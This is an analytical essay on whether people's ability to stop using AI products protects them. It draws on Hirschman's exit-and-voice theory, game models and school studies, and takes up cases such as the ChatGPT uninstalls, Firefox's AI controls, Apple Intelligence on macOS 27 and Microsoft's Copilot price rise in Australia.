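# When People Cannot Leave an AI System: Exit as a Safety Mechanism and Its Limits

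## Why being able to stop using an AI system counts as protection

In the study of markets and organizations, exit means responding to harm or decline by leaving a system or moving to another one. A common answer to worries about AI products is that anyone who dislikes one can stop using it, and for many people this is true. On February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, an American adult who objected could delete the ChatGPT app from her phone in seconds. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, recorded a 295% jump in US uninstalls of the app over the previous day, compared with an average day-to-day change of 9% over the month before. Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot, became the most popular iPhone app in the country the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

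A pupil in Los Angeles had no button to turn off the AI-written summaries that could appear above ordinary Google results on her district-owned school laptop. Google has said it will not separate search from its AI tools for schools, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). The summaries stopped appearing in mid-November 2026, when district officials disabled them.

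The adult decided for herself, but in the pupil's case the district was the chooser, the person or body that decides whether to use an AI system. The pupil was an affected person, someone who bears the system's effects whether or not they chose it or use it. A job applicant is also an affected person when an employer's software screens their résumé, and may never see the software.

The pupil and her parents did have voice, which means trying to change a system from within, by complaint, appeal, protest, bargaining or vote. The economist Albert Hirschman paired *voice* with *exit*, and *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) notes his suggestion that each often has more force when the other is present. The ChatGPT users used both. They could not give a reason by deleting the app, but they could in a review, and one-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday of the uninstalls.

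Four more terms describe obstacles to leaving. A switching cost is everything a person loses or spends by moving, including money, time, data, learned habits and relationships. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep people with a provider they would otherwise leave. Bundling means supplying an AI feature only together with something people need, so that refusing the AI means losing both, as with AI and search on the pupil's laptop. A default is the setting that applies when nobody makes a choice. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of interface design, gives the example of Notion, a note-taking program whose databases came with an AI summary field already in place, so users who did not want it had to delete it.

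### The argument from exit

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case that being able to leave protects people. In a 1962 passage reprinted in National Review, he wrote that the consumer is safe from coercion by a seller "because of the presence of other sellers with whom he can deal." He argued that other employers protect the employee in the same way, without supervision by a central authority. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises, each of which has some merit.

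People know their own interests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 while discussing AI friends and therapists. "They know what's valuable in their lives," he said of users, and he added that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. His example was people who use AI to rehearse a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. An outsider might see dependence and miss that the practice is useful. The premise requires only that people judge their own lives better, on the whole, than a regulator who has never met them. Patel, who called himself fairly libertarian on the matter, still doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. His doubt is fair, since continued use is weak evidence of benefit when a product is built to hold attention.

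AI providers compete with one another for users. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that works on competition policy, told the French competition authority in 2026 that ChatGPT had about 86% of worldwide chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 and about 65% by January 2026. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority, with Google's Gemini gaining. The two sources may measure share differently, but both show ChatGPT's share falling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, says that companies compete at every layer of the industry, from chips to apps, and that this rivalry "disciplines market power and benefits consumers."

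Providers lose revenue when users leave, so they try to keep them by improving. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, describes how this could work for safety. If two labs offer models of similar ability, buyers will compare them on risk and buy the safer one. He suggests that corporate leaders may already be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. ICLE also argues that a firm may behave well because a rival could displace it, even if none does.

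Rules made in advance may block useful products. Frazier draws on the economist W. Kip Viscusi's argument that when courts and regulators treat new risks more severely than familiar ones, they can keep out a new product that is safer than the old one. The harm from the delay goes unseen because the people who would have benefited never learn what they missed. ICLE concedes that acting too late is also risky, since harmful conduct can become entrenched, and describes the two risks as symmetrical.

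Together, these premises favor light regulation. If people can judge products, have alternatives and hurt the provider by leaving, the market corrects bad products faster than a legislature could, and without imposing one preference on everyone. A person can delete an app without hiring a lawyer, proving damage or persuading anyone that she is right.

The argument has considerably influenced AI policy, mostly as advice to protect competition and hold back on new rules. Neil Chilson (2025), testifying to the US House of Representatives, advised lawmakers to expand competition in AI by removing old regulatory barriers and "resisting the impulse to raise new ones." The trade association NetChoice holds that "the market is doing exactly what it's supposed to" and that old rules risk distorting it. In academic work, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) contends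 that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can mitigate most of the risks of chatbot output, making licensing and compulsory curation of training data unnecessary.

Few of these people want no law at all. Under the "permissionless innovation" that the writer Adam Thierer favors, government would still enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws in favor of a "minimally burdensome national standard," but would still let states enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The exception for children is consistent with the argument, because a child is seldom the one choosing.

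Critics of Friedman's general argument have long replied that having many sellers makes the choice *among* them voluntary, but the purchase itself is voluntary only if a person can also do without all of them. If every search engine came with AI summaries, a user could choose her search engine freely but could not search without AI.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, answers the argument more directly. He writes in the republican tradition of political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of unaccountable power over a person, even if nobody uses that power. Some suggest that social media users can simply delete their accounts. Hamilton replies that email, document storage and other basic services also collect data, so avoiding collection would mean disconnecting from the internet almost entirely, even for work. He adds that people who leave still live among those who stayed,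 under politicians and laws that the platforms helped to produce. His cases are advertising and social media algorithms, and both points apply much less to a chatbot that a person uses alone for recipes. The cases do show that people can be free to leave a system and still not be protected from it.

### Escape and discipline

Exit protects people in two ways. Those who leave an AI system are no longer harmed by it, and their departures push the provider to improve it, which also protects those who stay.

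Escape and discipline can each occur without the other. A user who quits a chatbot that gives her bad medical advice has escaped, even if the company never notices. The Pentagon episode looks more like discipline. After the uninstalls, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," and announced that the company would amend the contract to say that its systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This sequence fits the theory but does not prove that the departures caused the change, because Altman also faced bad reviews and public criticism that weekend. The 295% figure compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's and does not measure the share of users who left. In June, by Hale's account, ChatGPT still had more than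 a billion monthly users.

The risk of losing customers can discipline a provider even when some customers cannot leave. If a provider sells everyone the same product and a tenth of its customers are ready to leave, the other nine-tenths benefit from whatever the provider does to keep that tenth. The benefit stops where the provider can tell the two groups apart. For example, a company could fix its consumer app for adults who shop around and leave the version used in schools or offices unchanged.

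### Six conditions

Frazier is more careful than many advocates of competition, because he names the conditions exit needs to work. Consumers must understand the risks of the products on offer, and they must have a diverse range of models to choose from. He thought the first condition was arguably improving and the second was "far from satisfied," since OpenAI then held roughly 60% of the consumer market. Figures from later in the year were more encouraging than his assessment. Hamilton's objections add two more requirements, that the burden of leaving be bearable and that people get relief after they leave. The example of the pupil's laptop shows that users also need the authority to decide whether to leave, and exit can discipline a provider only if the provider responds to it.

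That makes six. They are an analytical tool for taking cases apart, and nobody should read them as an established finding from the literature.

| Condition | An example of its failure | Function it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the harm | A woman learns only months later that a company's AI was recording her calls and picking out key words. | Escape and discipline |
| Authority to decide | A pupil dislikes the AI summaries on a laptop whose settings the school district controls. | Escape and discipline |
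| An acceptable alternative | A tenant objects to AI screening, but every landlord in town uses it. | Escape and discipline |
| A bearable cost | A freelancer could avoid a company's data collection only by giving up the email account through which clients reach him. | Escape and discipline |
| Relief once gone | A man deletes his social media accounts and still lives under the politicians whom the feeds helped to elect. | Escape |
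| A provider that responds to departures | A company loses users of a free AI feature and changes nothing, because its income comes from elsewhere. | Discipline |

Leaving an AI system can free the user and discipline the provider, but people leave only if they have knowledge, authority, an alternative and losses they can bear. Each user must meet all four conditions to escape, but enough customers meeting them can discipline the provider even if others do not.

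Leaving an AI system works as an escape only if it brings the user relief, but it can discipline the provider either way. When the man in the table left, the platform lost a user, which may have disciplined it a little, but his own situation barely changed. Some of the gravest worries about AI also involve harms that people can't escape by leaving. Frazier admits that having many labs at the frontier may make loss of control over a system, or the theft of a model by criminals, more likely. Either would affect even people who have never used a chatbot.

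When the people with authority to stop using an AI system are not the people it affects, a provider that responds to departures responds to those with the authority. A school district that threatens to drop a product will get the provider's attention, but pupils gain from this only as far as the district wants what is good for them.

### How exit fails by degrees

A user can meet a condition partly, and so the answer to "can she leave?" is often neither yes nor no.

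A company can offer people a way to opt out and then attach a demand that few will meet. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, includes one from a user who wanted to keep his messages out of AI training. The platform offered an opt-out but asked him for screenshots showing that its models held his personal information, which most people have no way to produce. Individual complaints like this cannot show how common the practice is. *Imposing AI* found a milder form in Google's app store, where turning off an AI feature was not permanent and users had to do it repeatedly.

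In other cases a person can leave with some difficulty, and how much that difficulty matters depends on the person. A programmer may move his files to another service in an afternoon, while a pensioner who learned one program with her grandson's help may be unable to do the same.

Sometimes people cannot stop using an AI feature without leaving the product that contains it. *Imposing AI* reports that when Strava, an app for tracking runs and bicycle rides, introduced AI comments on users' activities, it gave them no option to turn the comments off. ICLE, citing the Italian competition authority, describes a similar limit in WhatsApp, where users can open a chat with a rival assistant but cannot remove the Meta AI elements from the screen. ICLE doubts that this harms competition, because Meta AI had under 1% of the chatbot market in January 2026. ICLE may well be right, but competition among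 assistants does not help a user who wants no assistant at all. She can avoid the feature only by leaving WhatsApp, which is hard because her friends and family are there.

How easily a user can leave may also change while the product stays the same. In *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Frazier and Jonathan Skrmetti, the attorney general of Tennessee, warned that chatbots with long-term memory would build up a profile from details such as an uploaded résumé or a request for a first-date restaurant. Each addition makes the service more useful and makes switching to a rival with no memory of the user less attractive. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, compare this with the years people spent building a following on a social network, which then kept many of them there. A user who could have left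 in her first week without losing anything may have a great deal to lose two years later.

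## The Nigerian railway and the theory of exit and voice

Hirschman's theory began with a visit to Nigeria in the mid-1960s, when he was studying projects that the World Bank had financed. Trucks were taking business from the state railway, even on long hauls of bulky goods such as peanuts, which traveled some 800 miles from the north to the ports. The railway's service stayed poor, although by the usual argument for competition, losing that traffic should have forced it to improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman concluded that competition from trucks was part of the reason the railway didn't improve.

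In his explanation, trains begin to arrive late, which hurts some shippers far more than others. Those hurt most switch to trucks first, because they have the most to gain from paying extra for reliability. They would also have complained the hardest and could have told the managers what was going wrong, so most of the complaints stop when they leave. The railway loses their business too, but the national treasury covers its deficits, and the managers carry on as before.

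Economists were used to price increases, where the first customers to leave are those who barely wanted the product. Hirschman argued that when quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued the product most, as long as they can buy something better at a higher price. If the only alternative is worse, these demanding customers stay and complain.

### A railway with 1,000 customers

An invented railway has 1,000 customers, each paying 100 a month. Late trains cost 200 of them 50 a month each in spoiled goods and missed sales, and cost the other 800 only 10 each. A truck is always on time and costs 20 a month more than the train. In any month, half of the 200 and one in 40 of the 800 would complain if they were still using the railway.

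| | Trains on time | Late trains, no trucks | Late trains, with trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway customers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Monthly fares | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Monthly complaints | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Monthly loss to all 1,000 shippers | 0 | 18,000 | 12,000 |

With trucks on the road, the 200 leave, because paying 20 extra is better than losing 50. The 800 stay, because paying 20 extra is worse than losing 10. The railway loses a fifth of its customers and five-sixths of its complaints.

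Suppose the railway costs 90,000 a month to run, and getting the trains back on time would cost another 5,000. Without a subsidy, the railway has gone from a profit of 10,000 to a loss of 10,000. The repair would bring back 20,000 in fares, so the managers pay for it. If the treasury covers any deficit, the managers have 90,000 to spend with or without the lost fares. They would have to fight with staff and suppliers to recover money they don't need, and only 20 people a month are asking for the repair.

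Whether the trucks do more good than harm depends on how well complaints work. Assume that the trucks end any chance of repair, and that without them the 120 complaints succeed with probability *p*. The expected monthly loss without trucks is then 18,000 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 12,000 lost with them when *p* is above one third. Closing the road would help the 800 shippers if complaints have any chance of success, but it would hurt the other 200 unless complaints succeed more than 60% of the time, because 50 × (1 − *p*) has to fall below 20.

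Hirschman thought exit sometimes worked better than this. In his view, a firm that depends on its sales does best with a mix of alert and inert customers, because the alert ones warn it by leaving and the inert ones keep paying, which gives it time and money to recover.

The railway's later history fits Hirschman's account but does not prove it. According to *Repositioning Railway Policy in Developing Countries for 21st Century Transport Needs* (2026), by the ICRC, a Nigerian government body, the network once dominated long-distance travel and freight, until inadequate maintenance, poor governance and competition from road transport undermined it. Bad maintenance could have ruined the railway even if Hirschman's mechanism played no part. Nigeria has since built new lines, including Abuja–Kaduna and Lagos–Ibadan. Its city water supply now has a similar structure. In Lagos and Benin City, the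 setting of *Silence and Voice in Nigeria's Hybrid Urban Water Markets*, private sellers compete with a state-run utility.

### Loyalty and the lazy monopoly

Voice survives longer if some of the demanding customers delay leaving out of attachment, which Hirschman called loyalty. If loyalty keeps half of the 200 shippers with the railway for six months, the managers receive 70 complaints a month instead of 20. Each loyal shipper gives up 30 a month by not taking a truck, and the other 800 benefit if the complaints succeed.

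Hirschman thought such people stay because they expect that they or someone else can still turn the organization around. He also thought loyalty was most useful when it looked least rational, because a nearly identical rival was available. Without some loyalty, everyone who noticed a decline would leave at once, and nobody would be left to push for improvement. But an organization can also cultivate loyalty to keep people from leaving or complaining, which gives it less reason to improve.

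Hirschman described a lazy monopoly, whose managers prefer a quiet life to higher profits. Competition restrains the textbook monopolist, which exploits its customers for profit, but a little competition makes life easier for the managers of a lazy monopoly because their most troublesome customers leave. Hirschman called one result an "exploitation of the poor by the lazy." Such an organization may be glad to help its critics leave. His political example was Latin American governments that encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

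Competing firms can produce the same result if they are all equally bad. Unhappy customers switch from one firm to another, so each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, and none of them gets a warning.

### The threat to leave as a game

Hirschman never wrote his theory as a formal model, and Scott Gehlbach was the first political scientist to do so. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organization's leaders can prevent members from leaving by choosing a better policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy. Members must give something up to build this capacity, but it gets them a share of what everyone saves by avoiding exit.

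*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a simpler game between a citizen and a government. Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax or cutting a service. She can exit, use voice or accept the loss in silence. If she uses voice, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then chooses whether to leave or stay.

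The outcome depends on three quantities. *E* is what the citizen gets by leaving, on a scale where staying and accepting the loss is 0. The burden of using voice is *c*, which can range from an afternoon of letter-writing to a prison sentence. *L* is what the government gains from keeping her, such as her vote, taxes or investment. Both *c* and *L* are above 0.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
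|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays in silence | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She uses voice and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She uses voice, the government ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She uses voice, the government ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

The game can be solved by working backward from the last move. A citizen whom the government has ignored leaves if *E* is above 0 and otherwise stays. The government can predict this. If she would stay, the government gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving way, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving way, so it gives way only if *L* is above 1.

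The citizen can work this out too. If *E* is 0 or less, she would lose *c* by complaining and gain nothing, so she stays and says nothing. If *E* is above 0 and *L* is 1 or less, she leaves without complaining. If *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1, she expects voice to succeed and uses it, unless *E* is greater than 1 − *c*, in which case leaving is better for her.

Suppose *c* is 0.2. A citizen with *E* = 0.5, facing a government with *L* = 2, complains and gets 0.8. If *L* is only 0.6, the government would ignore her, so she leaves and gets 0.5. A citizen with *E* = −0.3 gets nothing even where *L* is 2, because the government knows she will stay. A citizen with *E* = 0.9 leaves even though the government would have listened to her, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children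 to a private one.

Voice therefore works only when the threat to leave is credible and the other side depends on the person staying. In Hirschman's railway example, neither group of shippers meets both requirements. The 800 cannot credibly threaten to leave, because trucks would cost them more than the delays do. The 200 can, but the subsidized managers can do without their fares. The same requirements apply when the other side is an AI company, an employer or a public agency. An employee who could escape a required AI tool only by giving up her job may find it hard to make a credible threat to leave.

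Clark, Golder and Golder use the word "loyalty" differently from Hirschman. In their model, a citizen who stays has no attachment to the government and stays because she is powerless.

Clark, Golder and Golder then extend the game by letting the government decide whether to take the benefit. The government leaves citizens alone if it depends on them and they could leave, but takes from those who could not leave. People with real power may therefore never need to complain, so a lack of complaints could mean that people are satisfied, powerful or helpless. The protection does not automatically extend to everyone else. According to Clark, Golder and Golder, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 were responsive to industries whose skilled people could leave, and preyed on the rest of the population.

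Until 1989, most observers thought East Germany's government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens' support. That May, Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans their first credible way out since the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Protesters filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Wall. According to the model, the government had always depended on its people but could ignore them while they couldn't leave.

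Bluffing can also work. If the government does not know who could leave, people who could not leave may complain alongside those who could, and the government may give in to all of them. Clark, Golder and Golder therefore advise people with no credible exit threat to avoid revealing that they lack one.

### Does leaving weaken voice?

East Germany fits the railway story poorly, because people leaving encouraged others to protest. Hirschman acknowledged this in a 1993 essay on the collapse of the East German state, and accepted that exit and voice could work together. Many critics of his book have made the same objection, and add that a person may complain while leaving.

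Research on schools gives this objection some support. In a 1997 study of districts in New York City and suburban New Jersey, Mark Schneider and colleagues found that parents who had chosen a public school were more likely than comparable parents without a choice to join the parent-teacher association, volunteer and talk with other parents. The researchers tried to correct for the possibility that parents who choose are more involved to begin with, but could not rule it out entirely.

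The threat of exit can also work before anyone leaves. In 2001 Florida announced scholarships to help low-income pupils attend private schools. David Figlio and Cassandra Hart (2014) found that even before pupils could use the scholarships, test scores rose more at public schools with more private schools nearby. The gains were larger at schools with more reason to fear losing these pupils, as the game predicts.

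Chile's experience was closer to the railway's. From 1981 its government paid private schools a fixed sum for each pupil they enrolled, and many children left public schools. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola (2006) found no evidence that average results improved, but did find that the better public school pupils had moved to private schools. Chilean public schools also lost the payment for each pupil who left, so losing revenue is not always enough to make a school improve.

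Leaving can evidently strengthen voice or weaken it. The school studies suggest that it helps voice more when losing the people who might go would matter to the provider, and when those people are not just the most demanding ones.

### Voice without exit

In the game, people who cannot leave have no influence. Hirschman expected the opposite in cases like the railway, where he thought customers without trucks would "raise hell." *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Clark, Golder and Golder, defends him by objecting that their game starts after people have already organized, and so leaves out how being trapped can lead them to organize.

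The article borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can live without water or easily find a cheaper supply. As more people protest, others decide that joining is worthwhile, so the protest can grow suddenly. A dictator who does not know how much people will bear may raise the price in stages and retreat at the first signs of unrest. The protesters have influence because they have told him something he did not know, whereas in Clark, Golder and Golder's basic game the government already knows everything that matters.

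By this reasoning, a government responds most when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for most people, but the problem is not bad enough to make them organize. More choice could then make things worse if it lets just enough people leave to break up a protest. An AI user who would find it hard to move her history to a rival may be in this position, since the difficulty could keep her from leaving without being serious enough to make her protest. *Taking Voice Seriously* offers this as a theory and calls for experiments to test it.

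Part of the dispute is about whether voting is exit or voice. Clark, Golder and Golder count voting against a government as exit, because the voter withdraws support. Anyone who counts it as voice will say that people who cannot leave a country still have considerable influence in a democracy. Under either definition, their votes give them influence only if the government needs those votes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could end that kind of need. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people content, even if no AI system ever turns against anyone. In the game, this lowers *L*. A citizen might be as free to leave and complain as before, but once *L* drops to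 1 or below, the government does better by keeping what it took. How far this would go depends on how completely AI replaces human work and on whether elections still bind governments that no longer need their citizens' labor. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would be enough, because AI could also change how people form opinions and how states enforce their decisions. A right to leave would not help much either, since institutions would lose little when people left.

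### A right to leave and a realistic chance to leave

In the game, *E* is a given number. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked what determines it. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she responded to liberal writers who thought that religious and cultural groups could run their own affairs as long as members had a right to leave. Chandran Kukathas, for example, treated the freedom to leave as the main protection for individuals within a group.

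Okin replied that a formal right to leave may not be a realistic one, and that women and girls are often the least able to use it. The group that treats a girl badly also shapes her ability to leave. If it gives her little schooling, she has few ways of earning a living outside it. If she marries early, she may have children before she is old enough to think about leaving. And if everyone she trusts has taught her since childhood that a good woman obeys and stays, leaving may hardly occur to her as an option.

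Her difficulty leaving also weakens her position inside the group, because leaders can more easily ignore a woman if they know she has nowhere to go. Even a woman who could leave might have to give up her family, her religion and her home, when all she wanted was fair treatment within them. Kukathas worried more about giving the state the power to reform groups from outside, which is a serious worry, but it doesn't make leaving easier for the girl.

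The argument applies to AI when a person has grown up with a system or learned to do something only through it. An adult who starts using an AI writing tool at 40 can compare it with how she wrote before. Someone who has used one since she was seven may have no earlier writing to compare, and may not have learned to write without it. She could cancel the subscription as easily as the older woman, but she would give up much more.

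### When people would leave only together

Sometimes a person can leave easily but be worse off because everyone else has stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied whether college students used TikTok and Instagram because they valued the apps, or mainly because being the only one without them was worse.

The economists asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while others kept theirs, and what it would be worth to them to have all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own. Students responded to lists of possible payments, and the economists took the midpoint of the range in which each student's answer changed. A lottery picked some students to actually deactivate their accounts, so that careless answers could have consequences. According to Bursztyn's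 registration of the trial, the team planned to survey 1,000 students about TikTok and 500 in a second study, half of them about Instagram and half about navigation apps as a comparison.

In a 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average student wanted $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while others stayed on. To have everyone quit, themselves included, students would pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. A standard measure of consumer benefit would use only the first pair of numbers and show the apps making students much better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues counted the harm to people who go without the apps, they found that the apps made students worse off on average.

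They call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. A student who quits alone gets little relief because she misses whatever her friends are doing on the app. If she stays, the company keeps a user and has no sign that she wishes the app would disappear. The numbers are averages for college students over four weeks, and some students surely liked the apps for their own sake. The experiment also could not switch off an entire platform, so students partly had to imagine everyone quitting when they answered.

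An AI tool that someone uses alone, such as one that helps with a tax form, is unlikely to become a trap of this kind. The risk is greater where people compete. If most applicants for a job use AI to polish their letters, one who stops may look worse than the rest, even if all of them would rather write their own. She can delete the tool, but she also needs the others to stop, and they will do that only if something coordinates them, such as an agreement among applicants or a rule from the employer.

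## AI features built into browsers, computers and office software

If a browser or office program has a switch for the AI its maker has added, a user who dislikes the AI can turn it off and keep using the rest of the product. This small exit takes almost no effort or money, whereas Hirschman's shippers had to choose between a late train and an expensive truck. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft have each handled this kind of refusal differently.

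### One switch in Firefox

Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, describes the backlash he faced when he became chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He had told interviewers that he wanted to bring AI into Firefox, and users objected even though the features were optional and he had said so. Mozilla then sped up work on AI Controls, a setting that lets users turn off some or all of Firefox's AI features.

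He writes that "almost nobody used it." In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. Most people found tools such as translation valuable, and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI, which produces new text or images.

The users who complained were in a good position to be heard because anyone can install another browser in minutes, and Firefox's market share is small enough that Mozilla can't be careless with its users. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, voice works under these conditions.

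The argument for exit is strong for products like these because some rivals now compete by leaving AI out. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, cites DuckDuckGo, a browser and search engine that lets people leave its AI features off, and Obsidian, a note-taking program that offers AI only through add-ons. Someone tired of AI prompts in one note-taking program can switch to another if she is willing to move her notes.

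### Apple Intelligence on macOS 27

Apple Intelligence is a group of AI features that rewrite text, summarize notifications, create images and power a new version of the Siri assistant. Before macOS 27, the 2026 version of the Mac's operating system, one switch turned them all off. Using it also deleted the AI models from the device, according to UW–Madison's help page *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*. Apple removed the switch in macOS 27, and turning off individual features leaves the models on the drive, according to MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026).

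Apple's documentation supports the first of these reports. Its instructions for macOS 27 list a separate setting for each feature, including summaries in Messages, in Mail and in notifications. A user can also go back to an older assistant called Siri Classic, or block features through Screen Time, the menu that parents use to restrict a child's device. The list has no main switch, so Mac owners can turn off much of Apple Intelligence but have to find each setting themselves.

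It is less clear whether users can refuse all of Apple Intelligence. Tsai (2026), in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, first thought that turning off Siri would turn off the rest, but later doubted it. *Turn off Apple Intelligence*, by MacPaw, which sells software for clearing space on Macs, gives steps for disabling the system "completely" but adds that macOS 27 downloads the models regardless. Dormann (2026), a security analyst, reported that updating an iPhone to iOS 27 turned the features back on for people who had disabled them. He found the Screen Time settings, but could not tell whether the new Siri with everything blocked used more or less AI than Siri Classic with everything allowed.

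The blogger David Bushell had turned Apple Intelligence off but found its features running after he installed macOS 27. In a widely read complaint, he also wrote, mistakenly, that an earlier version had been sending personal data from his Mac every 15 minutes. *I Said No and Apple Said Yes* (Tsai, 2026) explains in a correction that the setting he had found only produces a report, for the user to read, of what Apple Intelligence has already sent. Tsai thinks the main complaint still holds, because Bushell had refused the feature and got it anyway. Bushell also had no option to stop his Mac from sending data to Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle more complex requests.

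There is a case for Apple's design, because once AI is part of search, mail and photo editing, someone has to decide which features a main switch covers. Enzor-DeMeo faced the same problem at Mozilla, since Firefox's translation is a form of AI that few people think of as AI. The Apple commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, compared demanding a main switch to demanding one for Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search. Tsai answers that Mac owners can turn off Spotlight, and that this is a good thing.

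By October Gruber was arguing that owners had reason to want the models removed, since a dozen gigabytes is a lot on a Mac with 256 gigabytes of storage. He also wrote that some institutions have rules against AI and won't allow macOS 27 until they can remove the AI features, so they can't buy new Macs that won't run an older version. Those institutions can put pressure on Apple in a way that a single owner can't. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs*, reports the suggestion that Apple may need to offer removal to protect hardware sales, though he calls the people who reject all AI tools "a vocal minority."

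Individual owners have turned to RemoveMacAI, a free tool that disables the features, deletes the models and blocks the Mac from downloading them again. Lovejoy's site warned that using it could be risky. Owners who manage to use it escape the AI but put hardly any pressure on Apple, which has already sold the computer and loses nothing when they remove the AI.

### The Microsoft 365 plan without Copilot

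Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian plans for home use and announced that prices would rise at each subscriber's next renewal. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

Microsoft also offered subscribers a Classic plan, which kept their old features at the old price, without Copilot. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million people by leaving this plan out of two emails and a blog post about the change. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers saw the Classic plan only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next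 page.

If the allegation is right, Microsoft showed the better offer to subscribers who were ready to give up Word but not to those who needed it for work, so the customers willing to leave no longer protected the rest. If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed for a year at the new prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more.

Microsoft also lets people turn Copilot off with settings that, according to its support page, it added to key apps such as Word. But a subscriber who turned Copilot off and stayed on the new plan still paid the higher price.

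Some customers found the Classic plan when they began to cancel, and their complaints helped other customers too. They reported the plan to the ACCC or discussed it on Reddit, and the regulator says that consumers' information was critical in alerting it to the conduct. Hirschman worried that customers who leave take their complaints with them, but these customers spoke up about what they found when they started to leave.

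Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Microsoft admits leaving the Classic plan out of the emails and the blog post. In its defense, the company argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" of the kind businesses make to departing customers. Such offers are common, and few people think a phone company must advertise the discount it keeps for customers who threaten to leave. Microsoft also described the plan publicly in January 2025. Maddocks still expects Microsoft to struggle with this defense, because the company claimed in the emails to be telling subscribers their choices but omitted the cheapest way to keep what they had.

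Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologized and offered refunds to almost three million Australians, according to AAP's *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion offers refunds*. Subscribers could switch to Classic and get the difference back, or do nothing and stay on the plan with Copilot. But one subscriber, Bishop (2025), wrote on Microsoft's support forum that when she used the link in her email, she was told she was "not eligible for this offer," and that support staff suggested trying again in 24 hours or canceling and resubscribing.

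The Australian court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on July 20, 2026. A week later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into how Microsoft presented the change there. British subscribers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA has made no finding, according to its official case page, *Microsoft* (2026).

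### What low use of an off switch shows

Mozilla's figures show that 1% of users turn off AI in their browser, but more may dislike it. A user turns AI off only if she dislikes it, knows about the switch and gets around to using it. The figure would be 1% if only 1% of users disliked the AI and all of them knew about the switch and used it, but also if 25% disliked it, a fifth of those knew about the switch and a fifth of those who knew used it.

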